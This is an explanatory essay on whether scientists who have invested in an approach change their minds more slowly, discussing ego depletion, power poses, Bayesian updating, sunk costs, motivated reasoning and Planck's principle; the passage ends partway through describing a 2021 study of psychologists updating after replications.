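# Do invested researchers change their minds more slowly? Evidence from science and AI, and what it predicts for AI safety research

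## What counts as investment, and what counts as changing one's mind

Scientists often spend most of a career on one approach to a problem. They learn its methods, publish in its favour, win grants for it and train students in it, and much of that loses value if the approach fails. Historians, psychologists and philosophers have long asked whether this investment makes researchers slower to accept evidence against their approach. The best-known answer is Planck's principle, named after the physicist Max Planck, who remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The question has come up more than once in artificial intelligence, where neural networks (systems of simple connected units that learn from data) overtook programs built from hand-written rules. It also matters for researchers who try to make advanced AI safe, because they have to guess what future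 systems will be like while developers keep changing how they build them.

Whether invested researchers change their minds more slowly depends on how one defines investment and a change of mind, and a dispute in psychology shows how easy it is to get both definitions wrong.

### Two psychologists and one failed replication

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so a person who has just resisted one temptation does worse at resisting the next. Roy Baumeister and his colleagues developed the theory in the 1990s. In 2010 Martin Hagger combined 198 results and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is sizeable for psychology. He then led a replication in which 23 laboratories ran the same procedure on more than 2,000 people. Discover Magazine reported that the combined effect was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95%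 confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

A few months later, Baumeister discussed the result in public with Michael Inzlicht, who had begun studying self-control because of him. In *The Future of Ego Depletion Research*, Baumeister said the replication had "no impact on my thinking", while Inzlicht said it had shaken his faith and that he felt less confident than six months before. Their views have since moved further apart. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht says he had hoped never to write about ego depletion again, and he considers the vast majority of the theory's thousand or so published studies dead. Baumeister argues in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that it may be the best replicated finding in social psychology.

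Describing Baumeister as a founder who could not let go and Inzlicht as a younger colleague who could is too simple. Baumeister objected that the replicators had dropped the stage in which participants form a habit that they must then break, so in his view nobody got depleted and the theory went untested. Inzlicht shared some of these criticisms, said at the time that he still believed depletion was real, and had just run a new depletion experiment of his own. He also had a stake in the question, because he had built a rival account in which tired people become less willing, rather than less able, to make an effort.

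### Belief, work and public stance

When people say that a researcher "updated", they may mean a change in credence, pursuit or public stance. Credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability. Pursuit is working on an approach, whether or not the researcher thinks it is the most likely to be right. Public stance is the view a researcher expresses to others. Only a change of credence in response to evidence is strictly updating, and it is the hardest of the three to observe.

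Dana Carney, a co-author of the 2010 paper that made "power poses" famous, gave an unusually complete account of all three. The paper had linked expansive postures to hormone levels and risk-taking. In a 2016 statement, which Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author* reproduces, Carney wrote that she did not think the effect was real. She added, as separate items, that she did not study it, discouraged others from studying it, no longer taught it and had posted her doubts on her website. Her research, public comments and beliefs changed at different times. Her laboratory worked on the topic between 2008 and 2011, and she stopped discussing it in the media more than five years before the statement, well before she had doubts. She still published papers on power poses in 2014 and 2015, just as the contrary evidence was starting to convince her, so anyone dating her change of mind from her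 publications would be wrong by years.

Most changes of mind leave even less of a public record. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) surveyed 316 scientists for *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, and 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. Only 17% of those cases were on the public record. Among people who had kept quiet, 68% felt too unsure to go further, 33% worried about hurting co-authors and 24% worried about how others would see it. The survey went out through social media and mailing lists, several of them for people interested in research methods, so the 44% may be too high for scientists in general. Because so many doubts stay private, a scientist's silence is poor evidence that they still believe a finding.

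In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. As Fischer (2026) explains in *Scientific Promise*, to accept a theory is to treat it "as if it were true", while to pursue it is to work on it, and scientists often pursue theories that deserve less belief than their rivals. Laudan's example is John Dalton's atomic theory. Most chemists of Dalton's day explained reactions by elective affinities, the tendency of elements to bond more readily with some elements than with others, and that theory had a century of support. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it predicted that substances combine in definite ratios, which gave chemists relative atomic weights to work out. Laudan argued that scientists should accept theories according to how many significant problems they have solved, and pursue them according to how quickly they solve new ones. A chemist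 could therefore have thought the affinity theory better supported while working full-time on Dalton's.

Fischer objects that a brand-new theory has no rate of progress to inspect, so the criterion cannot guide the first people to take it up. That is a fair objection, but the distinction does not depend on the criterion. Researchers can also stop working on something they still believe. David Hilbert's results on invariants, in algebra, solved a long-standing problem and so closed a line of research, and mathematicians who moved on still believed his results. Laudan later allowed for more than two attitudes, and *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) quotes him on a spectrum that includes merely entertaining a theory.

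Measuring a change in credence requires the claim to stay the same, and in practice claims often change. Amy Cuddy, Carney's co-author, gave a talk on power poses that drew tens of millions of views, according to Fortune (2016). She told TED that the key finding was that expansive postures make people feel more powerful. Lakens (2026) treats this effect on reported feelings separately, and notes that researchers still disagree about how far participants just report what they think the experimenter wants. Someone who gave up the claim about hormones but kept the claim about feelings would have changed their mind about only one of them. Baumeister also changed his theory of ego depletion a good deal while keeping its name. He first thought of willpower as a fuel that runs out, and later decided that the mind conserves what is left.

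For this reason, historians usually follow something larger than a single claim. Thomas Kuhn called it a paradigm, by which he meant the theories, methods and model problems that guide a research community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a paradigm can survive minor changes of theory, which makes it possible to tell a revision from a wholesale rejection. A camp is a group of researchers committed to one approach against a rival one. A safety agenda is a research programme meant to make advanced AI safe, with its own assumptions about what such AI will be like. Researchers can revise many beliefs while staying in the same paradigm, camp or agenda. They can also leave one for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, such as a better job.

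### How far should a belief move?

Suppose the claim is fixed and everyone's credences are known. It is still easy to misjudge who has updated well. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

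Suppose two researchers are comparing an old theory with a new one, and exactly one of the theories is right. Researcher A thinks the old theory has a 90% chance of being right, and researcher B thinks it has a 50% chance. A result arrives that is five times as probable under the new theory. A's odds on the old theory fall from 9:1 to 9:5, which is a probability of 9/14, or 64%. B's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:5, or 17%.

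Both have followed the rule exactly, but A still thinks the old theory is probably right, while B has nearly given it up. A colleague who met them both would likely call A stubborn. A second, independent result of the same strength would lower A's confidence in the old theory to 26% and B's to 4%. A therefore changes their mind one experiment later than B, even though neither has made an error in reasoning.

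A under-updates, by contrast, if A treats the five-to-one result as only two to one. The odds then go from 9:1 to 9:2, which leaves A at 82%. At that pace A would need four such results to drop below even odds, when two should have been enough. But someone who began at about 96% and updated correctly would also end up at 82%, so an observer can't tell the two cases apart without knowing where each person started.

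We also need to know how strong the evidence was, and experts may disagree about that in good faith. In the analysis that the researchers planned in advance for *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, the data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of around 0.3 standard deviations. That result should lower a believer's confidence in the effect from 90% to 69%, and an undecided colleague's from 50% to 20%. When the researchers included the participants whom their own rules excluded, the data were about equally likely either way, so nobody's confidence should have changed. The planned analysis deserves more weight because the researchers chose it before they saw the results, but a believer who didn't want to update could still cite the other one.

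Baumeister said the earlier replication had "no impact" on his thinking. This is a strong position, because it treats a null result as equally likely whether or not ego depletion exists (a likelihood ratio of exactly one). Later work gives some support to his objection that the earlier tasks were too weak. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), participants did a demanding task for 30 to 40 minutes. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effects were 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations, and the data favoured an effect by more than 700 to one. But Inzlicht points out that hundreds of the published successes also used weak tasks, typically five to seven minutes long by his estimate and sometimes only one minute. If short tasks deplete nobody, those successes need another explanation, and the obvious candidate is that journals are reluctant to print null results. The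 new evidence should raise confidence that long exertion has an effect, but it gives much less support to the theory as Baumeister's followers tested it for twenty years.

### What researchers have invested

Investment is what a researcher has already put into an approach and would partly lose by leaving it. Only some parts of that investment give the researcher a reason to carry on.

| Investment | Is it a reason to keep working on the approach? |
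|---|---|
| Money and time already spent | No. They are gone whatever the researcher does next. Equipment and data still count, but only for their future use. |
| Specialised skill | Yes. It makes further work cheaper and better, and retraining takes years. |
| Reputation | For the researcher's own interests, yes. It does not make the work more valuable to anyone else. |
| Position (a laboratory, grants, students) | Sometimes. A supervisor has duties to students halfway through a thesis, but these run out. |
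| Identity | It makes leaving painful, which is a personal cost and no scientific reason. |

The sunk-cost effect, which psychologists have tested in experiments, is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. Continuing with a method because one is skilled at it is different. Fischer notes that a theory may be worth pursuing for a community but not for a person with particular training and facilities. The reverse can also be true, as when a specialist of fifty may do more good with an ageing method than as a beginner with a new one.

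None of the five is a reason to believe the theory, but they may still affect belief. In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Hyland and Albarracin (2025) argue that the Bayesian standard ignores the mental effort of changing one's mind and the loss of standing and of one's place in a group. Their model starts from a form of Bayesian inference that trades off fit to the evidence against a penalty for moving away from one's earlier beliefs. When the penalty has its normal weight, the best trade-off is the ordinary Bayesian answer. If researcher A gave the penalty about 2.3 times that weight, a five-to-one result would count as two to one, and A would stop at 82%.

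Hyland and Albarracin consider such caution adaptive, and it may well be for the person who bears the consequences. But it still leaves A with a less accurate picture of the world. The consequences may also be milder than they seem. Hyland and Albarracin cite experiments in which American partisans expected far more backlash from their own side for dissenting than they received. It is an open question whether scientists misjudge their colleagues in the same way.

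### Selection and private evidence

Even if investment had no effect on how people reason, invested researchers would still hold on to their beliefs longer than others, because people choose a field partly for what they already believe. Baumeister spent about a year reading other people's studies and noticed that self-control seemed to wear out with use before he ran his first experiment on the subject, so his belief helped cause his investment. Comparing insiders with outsiders after a failed test therefore mixes up the effect of investment with the effect of having started at, say, 90% confidence rather than 50%.

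Researchers' own written forecasts are a promising way to measure under-updating, because they are harder to revise afterwards than memories are. Inzlicht said that before the 23-laboratory replication, 23 of 24 laboratories predicted that the procedure would produce an effect. That may partly reflect who joins such a project. Baumeister, however, remembered several investigators telling him they had complained that it would not work.

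Insiders may also have evidence that outsiders lack. Baumeister told Inzlicht that one graduate student after another had produced the basic depletion effect in his laboratory, while a drop in blood glucose had appeared once and never again. His admission about glucose makes his claim about the basic effect more credible, since it suggests that he accepted disappointing results from his own laboratory. But outsiders cannot check such experience or know how many failed attempts he forgot or never heard about. In the worked example, suppose A sees the public five-to-one result but also has private evidence that favours the old theory by 2.5 to one. A's odds on the old theory start at 9 to 1 and end at 9 to 2, or 82%. A has made no mistake in reaching this figure, although it is the same one that plain under-updating produced.

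Private evidence can also lead an insider to abandon a claim. Rohrer and colleagues stress that authors know things about their own studies that readers cannot find out. Carney disclosed that her team had tested 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking for the effect as they went, and that it had asked many questions about feelings of power and kept the ones that "worked". The experimenters had also known the hypothesis. An outsider with only the published paper had much less reason to doubt it than she did. But she had known most of these facts since 2010, and by her own account she changed her views only as contrary evidence came in from other laboratories about four or five years later.

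## The view that investment slows belief change

Many people who write about science would attribute a delay like Carney's to investment. They think researchers who have built a career on a claim resist evidence against it, and that those who have built more on it resist for longer. Planck wrote his version after a dispute of his own.

### Planck, Kuhn and Barber

In the 1890s Planck worked mainly on the second law of thermodynamics. The energeticists, led by Wilhelm Ostwald and Georg Helm, wanted to replace the thermodynamics Planck had learned with a general theory of energy. He could not persuade them, and later called this one of the most painful experiences of his scientific life. In his autobiography he concluded that new ideas in science do not win by persuading the people who reject them and "making them see the light". They win because those people die and a new generation grows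 up with the idea (translation from Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth*). In another passage, quoted on MacTutor, he says that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul".

This is one man's recollection, and even his own dispute fits it badly, since both he and Ostwald eventually changed their minds. According to Physics World's *Max Planck the reluctant revolutionary*, the energeticists were also attacking Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained entropy by the motion of atoms and thought the second law held only statistically. Planck's work assumed the law was absolute, so Boltzmann's theory threatened his investment too. Yet in 1900, at 42, Planck used Boltzmann's statistical method to derive his radiation law, and he later accepted the statistical view. Ostwald accepted atoms around 1908.

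Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, expected lifelong resistance to a new paradigm mainly from people whose productive careers had committed them to the older tradition. He did not consider this a fault, because scientists who gave up a paradigm at the first failure would never solve its hard puzzles. Early resisters also tend to have good arguments. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's when it appeared. Lavoisier's opponents counted the production of a combustible gas from carbon as evidence for their side, and his oxygen theory still could not explain it after winning acceptance.

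Kuhn also thought that arguments persuade most scientists eventually, until "only a few elderly hold-outs remain". For example, French opposition to the wave theory of light collapsed when Augustin Fresnel demonstrated a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. One of his opponents had shown that the theory predicted this spot, and had considered the prediction absurd. Kuhn therefore supports the claim that commitment slows belief change, but gives little support to the claim that opponents have to die before a new theory is accepted.

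In a 1961 paper in *Science*, the sociologist Bernard Barber complained that scholars had examined religious and ideological resistance to discovery but had neglected resistance by scientists themselves. The biologist Joshua Lederberg wrote in *Resistance to scientific discovery* (2004) that his interest in the topic dated from that paper. Barber looked for the sources of resistance in scientists' existing theories, ideas about method, professional standing, specialisation and membership of schools of thought. Older scientists have had more time to acquire these, although Barber added that some of them are keen champions of new ideas. On this account, age is only a rough proxy for investment, so the finding that age was a minor factor in the acceptance of Darwin's theory is stronger evidence against Planck's view than against Barber's.

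Scientists might also resist new ideas when they have nothing to lose. In *Obstructions to new ideas*, the mathematician Stephen Smale suggests that a scientist's picture of the field matures early, perhaps by the age of 30, much as a first language does. The scientist then tends to reject new ideas because they fall outside that picture. If Smale is right, someone who trained in the old framework and then left research would resist as much as someone who stayed and built a laboratory on it.

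The investment view therefore has to predict something that the other views don't. Suppose two researchers both start where researcher A did, at 90%, and see the same five-to-one result. Both should end at 64%, but if investment slows belief change, the more invested one will stop higher, say at 82%. Those who think that good evidence persuades everyone, or that holding on to a belief is usually reasonable, expect no such gap between researchers with the same prior credence and the same evidence, including private evidence.

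### Sunk costs

The sunk-cost effect is one mechanism that could produce the gap. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reported ten experiments on it, including one at a university theatre. The first 60 people to ask for a season ticket paid $15, $13 or $8, assigned at random. The researchers excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted how many tickets the other 54 used. Everyone held the same tickets, so the price should not have affected how often they went. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were not statistically significant.

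This famous result is fragile. In the overall analysis, price had no significant effect. The differences in the first half of the season were significant only on one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. The effect also lasted only about six months, while researchers stay with an approach for decades. Unlike the theatre-goers, though, researchers keep adding to their investment.

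The questionnaire studies gave much larger effects. In one, students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor launched a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last tenth of the budget to finish the project. In another version, nothing had been spent, and an employee proposed using $1 million to start such a plane. Of 60 students, 10 agreed. Arkes and Blumer then asked new groups to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average was 41 among people who imagined having spent the money and 34 among those who did not.

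That seven-point gap is the paper's result that bears most directly on belief, because the researchers assigned the investment and everyone heard the same bad news. But the two groups were judging different purchases, since $1 million would get the first group a finished $10 million plane and the second group a $1 million plane. A further version raised the second group's budget to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed, but they now had to pay ten times as much for the plane as the first group did to finish theirs. A student who ignored past spending might finish the nearly complete plane, refuse both of the others, and think the nearly complete one more likely to make money.

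The ski-trip experiment has a similar problem. Of 61 students who imagined having paid for two clashing trips, 33 chose the $100 trip over a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. Arkes and Blumer attributed this to the larger sunk cost. They then asked other students to imagine winning one of the trips in a radio contest, having spent nothing, and 44 of 86 chose the $100 trip. Many people in both versions probably treated a higher price as a sign of a better trip.

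Later work nevertheless supports the effect overall. Roth and colleagues combined 98 effect sizes in 2014 and found it robust. The evidence is more mixed for Arkes and Blumer's explanation that people don't want to seem wasteful. Zhu and Feldman repeated three of Arkes's 1996 studies on avoiding waste in *Revisiting the psychology of waste* (2025), under a plan that the journal reviewed in advance. Two replicated. The third did not, but its scenario failed to create the intended impression of waste, so the result provides little evidence about the theory.

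Sunk costs can affect judgement as well as choice. *Wronging past rights* (Meyers, Białek and colleagues, 2019) reports preregistered experiments with 1,592 people. Participants were more willing to go ahead with a futile and immoral action when someone had already invested in it, and they judged it more acceptable.

It is less clear how much of this applies to researchers, who mostly invest time. According to *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023), Dilip Soman's experiments in 2001 found a weaker effect for time than for money. But personal responsibility may strengthen the effect for scientists, who usually choose their own approach. Barry Staw found in 1976 that business students put more money into a failing option when they felt responsible for choosing it. Knowing about the error doesn't seem to protect people from it. When Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics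 students who had studied sunk costs that semester, about a third chose the expensive trip, the same share as among psychology students who had never taken economics. This is weak evidence, though, given the doubts about that question.

### Motivated reasoning

Someone can commit the sunk cost fallacy with accurate beliefs, as when a company president finishes a plane that he expects to fail. Motivated reasoning affects the beliefs themselves, because it means reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to be true. In 1990 the psychologist Ziva Kunda described how people do this when they evaluate, interpret and remember evidence. They usually feel objective, because they still need reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer.

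In science, an invested researcher might check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one. Almost every study has flaws, so the extra checking would find some, and the researcher would then give the result less weight and change their mind less. Every criticism may be correct, but the researcher is still biased if they didn't check the welcome studies as carefully. Baumeister's complaint about the replication could be an example, or it could be a sound objection from someone who knows the method well.

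The two mechanisms should slow belief change in different people. The sunk-cost effect should be stronger in a scientist who has spent forty years on an approach and retires next month, with little income or position left to lose. Motivated reasoning about money and position should be stronger in a new professor with a large grant, who has spent little time on the approach but could lose a great deal. Either of them could also be motivated by reputation and identity.

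In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested whether reviewers treat welcome and unwelcome results alike. He chose 75 guest reviewers from a behaviourist journal. Critics of behaviourism were arguing that rewarding children for an activity undermines their own interest in it, and most behaviourists denied this. Mahoney wrote a fictitious study of the question and sent it out in five versions with the same introduction and methods. In one version the rewarded children stayed more interested, and in another he swapped the labels so that they became less interested. A third had no results. The last two had ambiguous results, which he interpreted in favour of rewards in one discussion section and against them in the other. He received 67 reviews and scored the ratings from 0 to 6.

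| Version of the study | Rating of the methods | Recommendation | Reviewers who spotted an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards worked | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3 of 12 |
| Rewards backfired | 2.4 | 1.8 | 10 of 14 |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5 of 14 |
| Ambiguous, discussion favours rewards | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 of 13 |
| Ambiguous, discussion opposes rewards | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4 of 14 |

The methods section accidentally described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Most reviewers who saw the unwelcome result noticed the error, while most who saw the welcome result missed it, as one would expect if people check unwelcome results more carefully.

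The numbers are small, and reviewers treated the ambiguous study at least as harshly when its authors took the behaviourist side, which complicates the finding. Reviewers also agreed very little with each other. Their agreement about the methods was 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, although they had predicted 0.69. Mahoney inferred their beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, and he had no comparison group of critics or neutral psychologists.

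The comparison group matters because reviewers without a known stake also favour some results. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals a trial that reported either a positive finding or no difference. The reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated its methods lower. A general preference for positive findings cannot fully explain Mahoney's result, because his unwelcome version reported a clear effect in the opposite direction. But his figures may well be too high. Discover Magazine noted that the few earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects than a later preregistered experiment with dummy submissions.

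Jonathan Koehler's 1993 experiments measured the effect of belief more directly. According to *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning about Inference*, he first found that graduate students in science rated research reports more favourably when they agreed with the conclusions. He concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly if they agree with its results, and become sceptical if they don't.

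Koehler then studied working scientists with strong views about extrasensory perception. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and roughly 74 (38%) and 39 (30%) replied. Each judged a hypothetical telepathy experiment of high or low quality, with positive or negative results, except for some parapsychologists who got a version with no results. Both groups gave better ratings to studies that agreed with them. The sceptics did so slightly more, though the difference was only marginally significant.

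That last detail fits poorly with the investment view. Parapsychologists had built careers on the subject, and most sceptics presumably worked on something else, so the parapsychologists should have been more biased. Perhaps the sceptics had invested their identity in the dispute, or just held stronger beliefs.

Strong belief can produce Koehler's pattern without any error in reasoning. Suppose a researcher gives the old theory a 90% chance of being true and thinks 80% of studies are sound. A sound study always supports the true theory, and a flawed one is equally likely to support either. If a study supports the new theory, the researcher should conclude that it has only a 44% chance of being sound. If it supports the old theory, the figure is 88%. An undecided colleague would say 80% in both cases. Koehler himself thought the ratings he found might be defensible on Bayesian grounds.

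A's mistake would be to count the same doubt twice. Given these assumptions, one study in favour of the new theory should lower A's confidence in the old one from 90% to 50%. But if A first marks the study down to a 44% chance of being sound, and then uses that figure to decide how far to update, A's confidence falls only to 78%. Quality ratings can't show whether scientists do this, because that requires knowing their confidence in the theory before and after they see the study.

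### From experiments to a scientist's own field

Students imagining an airline for a few minutes differ greatly from scientists who have worked on a problem for twenty years. The scientists know more, have rivals who check their work, and have far more to lose. Studies that compare scientists with other people, or experienced scientists with beginners, have had mixed results on whether expertise helps. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Preexisting Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations of Hypothetical Research Findings*, found that prior beliefs influenced psychological scientists (graduate students and faculty) more than undergraduates, even though only the scientists recognised weak experimental results.

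For *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, Hermer, Irwin and colleagues (2023) asked researchers to interpret ambiguous graphs. By contrast, their results suggest that people rely less on prior expectations as they gain scientific experience. Hermer and colleagues do not regard this as an improvement, because researchers at all levels relied on p-values instead. Both findings can be true if experts have stronger opinions about hypotheses in their own discipline than about an unfamiliar graph.

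People also defend beliefs they have invested almost nothing in. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to guess a study's outcome before reading about it, and those who had guessed right rated its methods more highly. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters, then told them that the cases were invented. People tended to keep the belief anyway, especially if they had written an explanation of why it might be true. Scientists write such explanations as part of their job, so a theorist could become attached to a theory by repeatedly defending it, even with no grant or reputation at stake.

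These results make it harder to attribute Mahoney's and Koehler's findings to investment. Neither compared more and less invested scientists who started with the same credence. Arkes and Blumer did vary investment, but they tested students on a hypothetical scenario about a plane. The prediction that distinguishes the investment view from its rivals is therefore plausible, but these experiments leave it largely untested.

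Unlike the people in all these studies, scientists also produce much of the evidence themselves. Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues (1986), in *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?*, argue that researchers often revise a procedure until it gives the result their theory predicts. Their main case is the sleeper effect, in which a message from an untrusted source becomes more persuasive with time, and which psychologists pursued for 40 years. The resulting successes hold only under narrow conditions, but researchers describe them as general. A researcher who blames each failure on the procedure but treats each success as a test of the theory may see very little evidence against it. They could apply Bayes' rule correctly to the results they count and still change their mind years late. Leading scientists may also influence what evidence their whole field produces, which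 is one possible reason why outsiders published more in some areas of the life sciences after a leading scientist died.

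## The view that good evidence persuades invested scientists too

Some historians, philosophers and psychologists think Planck misjudged his colleagues. They think most scientists accept a new theory within years once the evidence for it is strong, even if they have built careers on the old one. On this view, people remember the holdouts because there were so few.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives several examples in *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*. Newton had little authority when he first published his theory of light, in a short article that offered little experimental evidence for many of its claims, but the article still persuaded many readers. Thirty years later, his *Opticks* presented the theory with far more experiments, and most natural philosophers accepted it within a few years. Chemists resisted Lavoisier's half-formed ideas but accepted his finished theory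 within a few years. Joseph Priestley was an exception who believed until his death in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off.

Mercier also cites the historian I. Bernard Cohen, who noted that Planck himself convinced most of his peers, not only the young. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought quantum theory took eleven years to win final acceptance, according to Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020). Even in the dispute that made Planck so gloomy, his ideas on thermodynamics went from rejection to general acceptance in little more than ten years, by his own rough dates. Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade physicists, was fourteen years older than Planck.

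These examples include only theories that won, so they leave out any good theory that opponents managed to suppress. Mercier also says that scientists accept a theory quickly if it is well supported, and he excuses the slow acceptance of Copernicus's theory because at first it could not explain why nobody feels the Earth move. That explanation is reasonable, but one could excuse any delay in the same way. A test of the view has to measure the strength of the evidence without looking at when scientists accepted the theory.

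Darwin persuaded most of his colleagues of evolution long before biologists agreed on how it happened. Mercier says Darwin's colleagues accepted the heart of his ideas shortly after he published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. According to *Darwinism and Victorian Values* (1992), almost all surveys of the debate agree that opinion had turned firmly towards evolution by the late 1860s. But natural selection, Darwin's main explanation of how species change, lost support later in the century, and by 1900 biologists were speaking of its eclipse.

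Mercier accepts that some fields, such as political science, reach agreement more slowly than particle physics because their data are less precise. The neurobiologist Samuel Barondes (2014), in *Science Advances By Funerals*, likewise thinks that ideas change faster where decisive experiments are easy.

### Why scientists convert at different times

Even if strong evidence persuades nearly everyone, some scientists accept a theory ten years before others. In a 1989 paper, *Dominance and the Disunity of Method*, Larry Laudan and the historian Rachel Laudan argued that this happens because scientists apply different standards. One may accept a theory because it explains many known facts, while another waits until it has predicted something surprising. The first scientist converts early and helps to develop the theory, which may then produce the prediction that the second one wanted. Once the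 theory beats its rivals by every standard in use, the whole field accepts it, although its members still disagree about standards. The Laudans' main example was the conversion of geologists in the 1960s.

In the simplest case, some scientists just need to be more confident than others before they accept a theory. Suppose three researchers all give a new theory a 10% chance of being right, and independent results arrive that each favour it by five to one. All three follow Bayes' rule, so their credences rise together to 36% after one result, then 74%, 93%, 98.6% and 99.7%. If they accept a theory at 70%, 90% and 99% respectively, the first accepts it after two results, the second after three and the third after five. A historian who knew only when each researcher accepted the theory would think the third was stubborn, even though all three had the same credence throughout.

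A strict standard can still come from investment. A researcher might demand a surprising prediction from the new theory because it has not made one yet. One way to check is to ask whether they demanded the same of the old theory when they adopted it. If they did not, their standard probably comes from their investment in the old theory.

### Are the holdouts older?

If investment builds up over a career and strongly slows belief change, older scientists should accept new theories later. Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested this in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by looking at how British scientists responded to Darwin. The small minority who still rejected evolution after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it. But among the majority who had accepted it by 1869, age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they converted.

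Some writers say that Hull and his colleagues confirmed Planck's principle, while Hektoen International reports that age had no influence on acceptance among 78 scientists whose written opinions researchers followed from 1859 to 1869. Both readings could arise from the 1978 result, in which age helped to predict who would hold out for more than ten years but not who would convert first. Evolution won acceptance without most of the older converts, or most of their opponents, having to die. The age gap might also exist because scientists who had worked longer with the idea of fixed species started out more confident of it in 1859.

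One of the three, the economist Arthur Diamond, then ran a similar test on his own discipline. *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980) classified 117 people by whether they practised cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study economic history. Year of birth was a statistically significant predictor of acceptance, but it explained less than 10% of the variance. Diamond also tried to test whether age affected acceptance of the theory of marginal utility, which values a good by the benefit of one more unit of it. He thought this test was of questionable value, partly because the accepters in his sample had been between 4 and 34 years old when economists introduced the theory in 1871. Few people that young could already have built a career on a different theory.

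Diamond's cliometrics study measured historians' use of the new methods more than their belief in them. A sixty-year-old historian might have thought the methods were sound but never learned the statistics, and Diamond would have counted that person as a non-cliometrician. Even the small effect of age that he found could therefore overstate the effect of age on belief.

The same problem affects two larger studies that seem to support Planck. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 12 million scientists between 1960 and 2020. As the scientists aged, they produced less work that displaced earlier ideas and more that connected existing ones, and the researchers suggest that the scientists had become attached to the ideas behind their careers. According to Diverse Education, Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen found that biomedical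 scientists were more likely to try newer ideas early in their careers. Both results concern what scientists work on, and an older scientist who fully believes a new theory may have good reason to leave its development to people with more recent training.

The main objection to all these studies is that age is a poor measure of investment. A sixty-year-old scientist may have changed fields last year, and a thirty-five-year-old may have built a whole career on one method. A poor measure can make a large effect look small. Suppose investment correlates 0.6 with resistance and 0.5 with age, and age affects resistance only through investment. Age would then correlate 0.3 with resistance (0.6 × 0.5) and explain 9% of its variance, about what Diamond found, while investment would explain 36%.

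Defenders of the persuasion view can reply that Planck's claim was about generations, so age is the right measure for testing it. They can also question the 0.5 correlation between age and investment. In a field where nearly everyone trained in the old approach and stayed with it, age should track investment more closely. If the correlation were 0.8, the same result for age would mean investment explained only about 14% of the variance.

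But age brings security as well as investment. A senior professor can support an unpopular theory when a beginner might lose a job for doing so, and this could offset some of the effect of greater investment. H. Gilman McCann studied chemistry papers written between 1760 and 1795 and found that younger authors used Lavoisier's oxygen theory more. Yet the first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier, and the young took the lead only after 1785, when the theory was already winning. A weak overall effect of age could therefore hide two stronger, opposing effects. So the reply succeeds against Planck's claim about age, but it doesn't settle whether investment makes researchers slower to change their minds.

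### Psychologists before and after a replication

A better test asks scientists what they believe, shows them strong evidence and asks them again. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (Alexander McDiarmid, 2021) did this with 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students to faculty, and is the most direct test of the question so far.

Each participant read summaries of three published findings, mostly from social psychology. Many laboratories were about to replicate each finding, or had done so but not yet released the results. Participants estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, which McDiarmid defined as larger than 0.1 standard deviations. They also rated how much they wanted future research to support or refute each finding. Twelve to eighteen months later, they read the replication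 results and gave new estimates.

McDiarmid calculated how much each person's belief should have changed. He turned each person's first answers into a bell curve of possible effect sizes and combined it with the replication result, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. In his example, a psychologist's best guess is 0.25, with an 85% chance that the effect exceeds 0.1, which implies a curve with a standard deviation of about 0.145. A large replication then finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. Because the replication is far more precise than the psychologist's guess, the combined estimate is about 0.07, and the chance that the effect exceeds 0.1 falls from 85% to 27%.

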